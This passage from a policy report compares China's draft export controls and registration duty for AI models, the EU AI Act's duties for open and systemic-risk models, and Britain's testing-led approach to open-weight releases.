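Foreigners could still use even the restricted models through a website, an app or an API, which lets one program use another. In published answers to reporters, a commerce ministry spokesperson said the test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Using K3 through Moonshot's own service doesn't move the model's weights. If Moonshot installed a restricted model on a foreign customer's computers, the weights would leave China and Moonshot would need a licence. The company could get a licence automatically to put the model on its own cloud servers abroad, which the ministry considers less risky.

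The ministry also excludes "lightweight" versions that run on a user's own device. This exclusion fits the principle less well, since their weights do leave the country, but presumably officials care less about small models.

The exclusion has a commercial benefit. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) points out that DeepSeek and Alibaba could keep expanding abroad while Beijing monitored transfers of the technology itself. The American directive of June 2026 took the opposite approach and required a licence for foreigners to use two hosted models. China's approach does less to stop misuse, since a foreign criminal can send harmful requests to a hosted model too. It also leaves foreign companies free to distil Chinese models.

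#### What happens to open releases

The draft does not cover technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. It therefore does not apply to K3's weights, and people who have downloaded them do not need to do anything.

New open-source releases are not exempt. A developer of a restricted model would have to apply for a licence, which the government would grant automatically. The ministry says companies could in most cases export as soon as they had reported. According to Xinhua, the ministry explains that it wants to support an open-source "ecosystem". Unlike the American exemption for published information, this arrangement would let officials learn of a release before it happened.

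Automatic licences would presumably not apply to banned technologies, so the ban on AI that creates malicious code could matter a great deal for open weights. The ban will hardly affect companies like Z.ai if officials apply it only to purpose-built hacking tools, but it could stop the release of China's best open-weight models if they apply it to any model that can write effective malware.

### Registration before export

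Effective immediately, and until the revised list comes into force, companies must register with the commerce ministry before exporting any technology in the draft, including exports they had begun but not finished. The requirement applies if they transfer ownership of the technology to someone abroad, license it for use abroad, or come under a foreign owner's control. The ministry can add other cases.

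Under registration, which is not a licence, each company judges for itself whether its technology is covered, then gives details of itself and the recipient, the destination, the intended use and the expected value of the deal. This works for a contract with one customer but suits an open-weight release poorly, because the recipients could be anyone in any country.

Developers nevertheless seem to think that the duty to register covers open releases. On 22 October a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The next day MiniMax confirmed in a statement to the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had registered, but only for some of its models.

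DeepSeek and MiniMax had both finished registering within a week of the announcement, so registration need not delay a release by much. But both companies are well known, and the government had good reason to publicise cases that would reassure foreign customers. If another developer had struggled to register, state media would have been less likely to mention it.

Moonshot's release of the Kimi K3.1 Pro weights on 4 November, 19 days after the duty took effect, is better evidence. The model's hacking ability makes it the kind of model a cautious government would have stopped. It isn't publicly known whether Moonshot registered the release or what officials said about it.

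### Has the draft become law?

The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. Token Runner found no final version on the ministry's website on 28 October, and none appears to have come out since. If that is right, the registration duty still applies, but the draft's licences and bans do not.

China has used the same list to control other technologies. In January 2025 the ministry proposed restricting some battery technology, and it issued the final rule that July. If the AI rules took as long, they would come into force around April 2027. In August 2020 the ministry added technology for personalised recommendations to the list, which gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok.

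The main effect on people outside China would be that they could lose access to the weights of future models if officials refused or delayed a licence. Chinese developers might also publish smaller models to stay below the thresholds, and offer their largest ones only as services.

### Supervision or a closing door?

CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* treats the draft as a sign that China may be moving away from its long-standing support for open-weight models. But Leonhard Xu of the consultancy Sinolytics told reporters that export control does not mean a ban in most cases, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology Amid US Trade Truce* (2026). The draft promises automatic licences but still requires developers to ask for them. This fits Webster's August account of a government that wants both openness and control, though he was not commenting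 on the draft.

Other commentators focus on trade more than safety. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar, told Global Times that the list helps stop other countries from "cherry-picking" China's most advanced technologies. Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, warned that Washington might retaliate with restrictions of its own, according to China Money Network. The draft also covers solar technology, where China leads the world and the risk of misuse is much smaller, so commercial advantage is surely part of its purpose.

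The evidence so far favours supervision, because the government has kept letting companies publish very capable models. But CNAS is right that something has changed. Once the rules are final, a ministry could stop a release by withholding a licence, whereas before October it would have had to improvise a way to do so.

### The European Union: fewer duties for most open models

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates general-purpose models whether they are open or closed. Since August 2025, anyone who puts a new one on the European market has had four main duties:

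- keep technical documentation for the authorities;
- give companies that build on the model the information they need;
- have a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

The Act lifts the first two duties from open-source models. It also exempts their developers outside the EU from having to appoint a representative there. Lawmakers reasoned that a company that publishes its weights, along with information about the model's architecture and use, has already disclosed much of what the documents would contain. Weights reveal very little about training data, so the copyright policy and the summary remain compulsory.

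To qualify, the licence must let people use, change and share the model freely. The European Commission, which enforces these rules, said in July 2025 that a licence fails if it forbids commercial use or requires users above a certain size to get separate permission. K3's licence would probably fail because it sets special terms for large hosting companies. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model usually avoids these duties, because under the Commission's guidance it normally counts as a new provider only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

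The relief ends if a model poses "systemic risk", meaning its capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes this for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. By the estimates given earlier, DeepSeek's V3 used about a third of that, so it would keep the relief under a suitable licence. Llama 3.1 405B used almost four times the threshold. A developer can try to persuade the Commission that a large model is safe, and the Commission can add a smaller model that it considers dangerous.

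The developer of a systemic-risk model has to notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties apply even if the model is open, because the usual exemptions for open models are based on transparency, and being able to inspect a model does not make it less dangerous. The Act's preamble says that early notice is especially important for a planned open release, since safety measures may be harder to apply afterwards.

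Some of these duties suit hosted models better than open ones. A developer can't easily report incidents that happen on strangers' computers, and it makes no sense to guard weights from theft after publishing them. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 therefore ends its security measures once the weights are public. It also exempts models less capable than one people can already download, as Biden's AI Diffusion Rule did.

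The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order it to withdraw a model from the market. Neither power can remove copies that people have already downloaded, and a Chinese laboratory with no European business may not worry much about a fine. The rules will probably most affect companies like Mistral and Meta, which have staff and customers in Europe.

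Europe also worries about depending on foreign suppliers. *Towards European open digital ecosystems*, from the Brussels think tank CFG, warns that switching from closed American models to open Chinese ones would only exchange one dependency for another. This is partly right, because the October draft would let Beijing decide whether European companies get new models, though they could keep the ones they had already downloaded.

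### Britain: measure first

Britain has no general law on AI models and does not require developers to get permission before publishing weights. In 2024 a House of Lords committee recommended a careful approach to openness. It worried that a dangerous open model might be impossible to recall, and that large companies could use safety rules to shut out competitors. The Labour government elected that July promised requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

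Britain funds the AI Security Institute (AISI), whose technical staff test models, estimate how far open models trail closed ones, and study safeguards. AISI has no power to block a release, but companies voluntarily give it early access to closed models, and it can download open-weight models like anyone else.

This approach suits a medium-sized country. Most of the leading open-weight models come from China and the United States, so a British ban on publishing would stop very few of them, while tests are useful wherever a model was made. AISI's estimates of the lag in cyber skills, for example, give banks and hospitals a rough idea of how long they have to prepare. But a warning only helps people who act on it. AISI can tell a water company that Kimi K3.1 Pro is dangerous, but it can't patch the company's computers.

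In 2025 the British government proposed making it illegal to possess or distribute AI tools designed to create sexual images of children. Some of these tools are adapted versions of open image models such as Stable Diffusion, which the London company Stability AI helped to release in 2022. The proposal would punish people who make or share the harmful versions, but would not restrict the general models.

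Britain also commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio leads with more than 100 other experts. The 2026 edition concludes that open-weight models bring important benefits for research and business, especially for people with few resources. It sets these benefits against the problems that released weights cannot be recalled, their safeguards can be removed, and their misuse is hard to trace. The report does not recommend for or against open release, because it is meant to summarise the evidence for governments, and that evidence supports more than one policy.

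### What each government is protecting

Under the October draft, if a company in Shenzhen wanted to publish the weights of a model with three trillion parameters, Chinese officials would want to know before the weights left the country. They are protecting state secrets, China's computer networks and their control over a national asset. The draft leaves out online services, so they seem less concerned about what a foreign criminal might do to foreign victims.

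The European Commission would ask for safety tests and a summary of the training data. The AI Act protects people in the European market, including authors whose work a model's developer may have copied, so where the model was made matters less than whether anyone offers it to Europeans.

British officials would download an open-weight model and test what it can do. They mainly want to protect the country's ability to prepare for attacks, and have accepted that they can't control who publishes models. American officials would test it too, but they have been more concerned with keeping their country's lead over China, and would worry about how many Americans started using the model.
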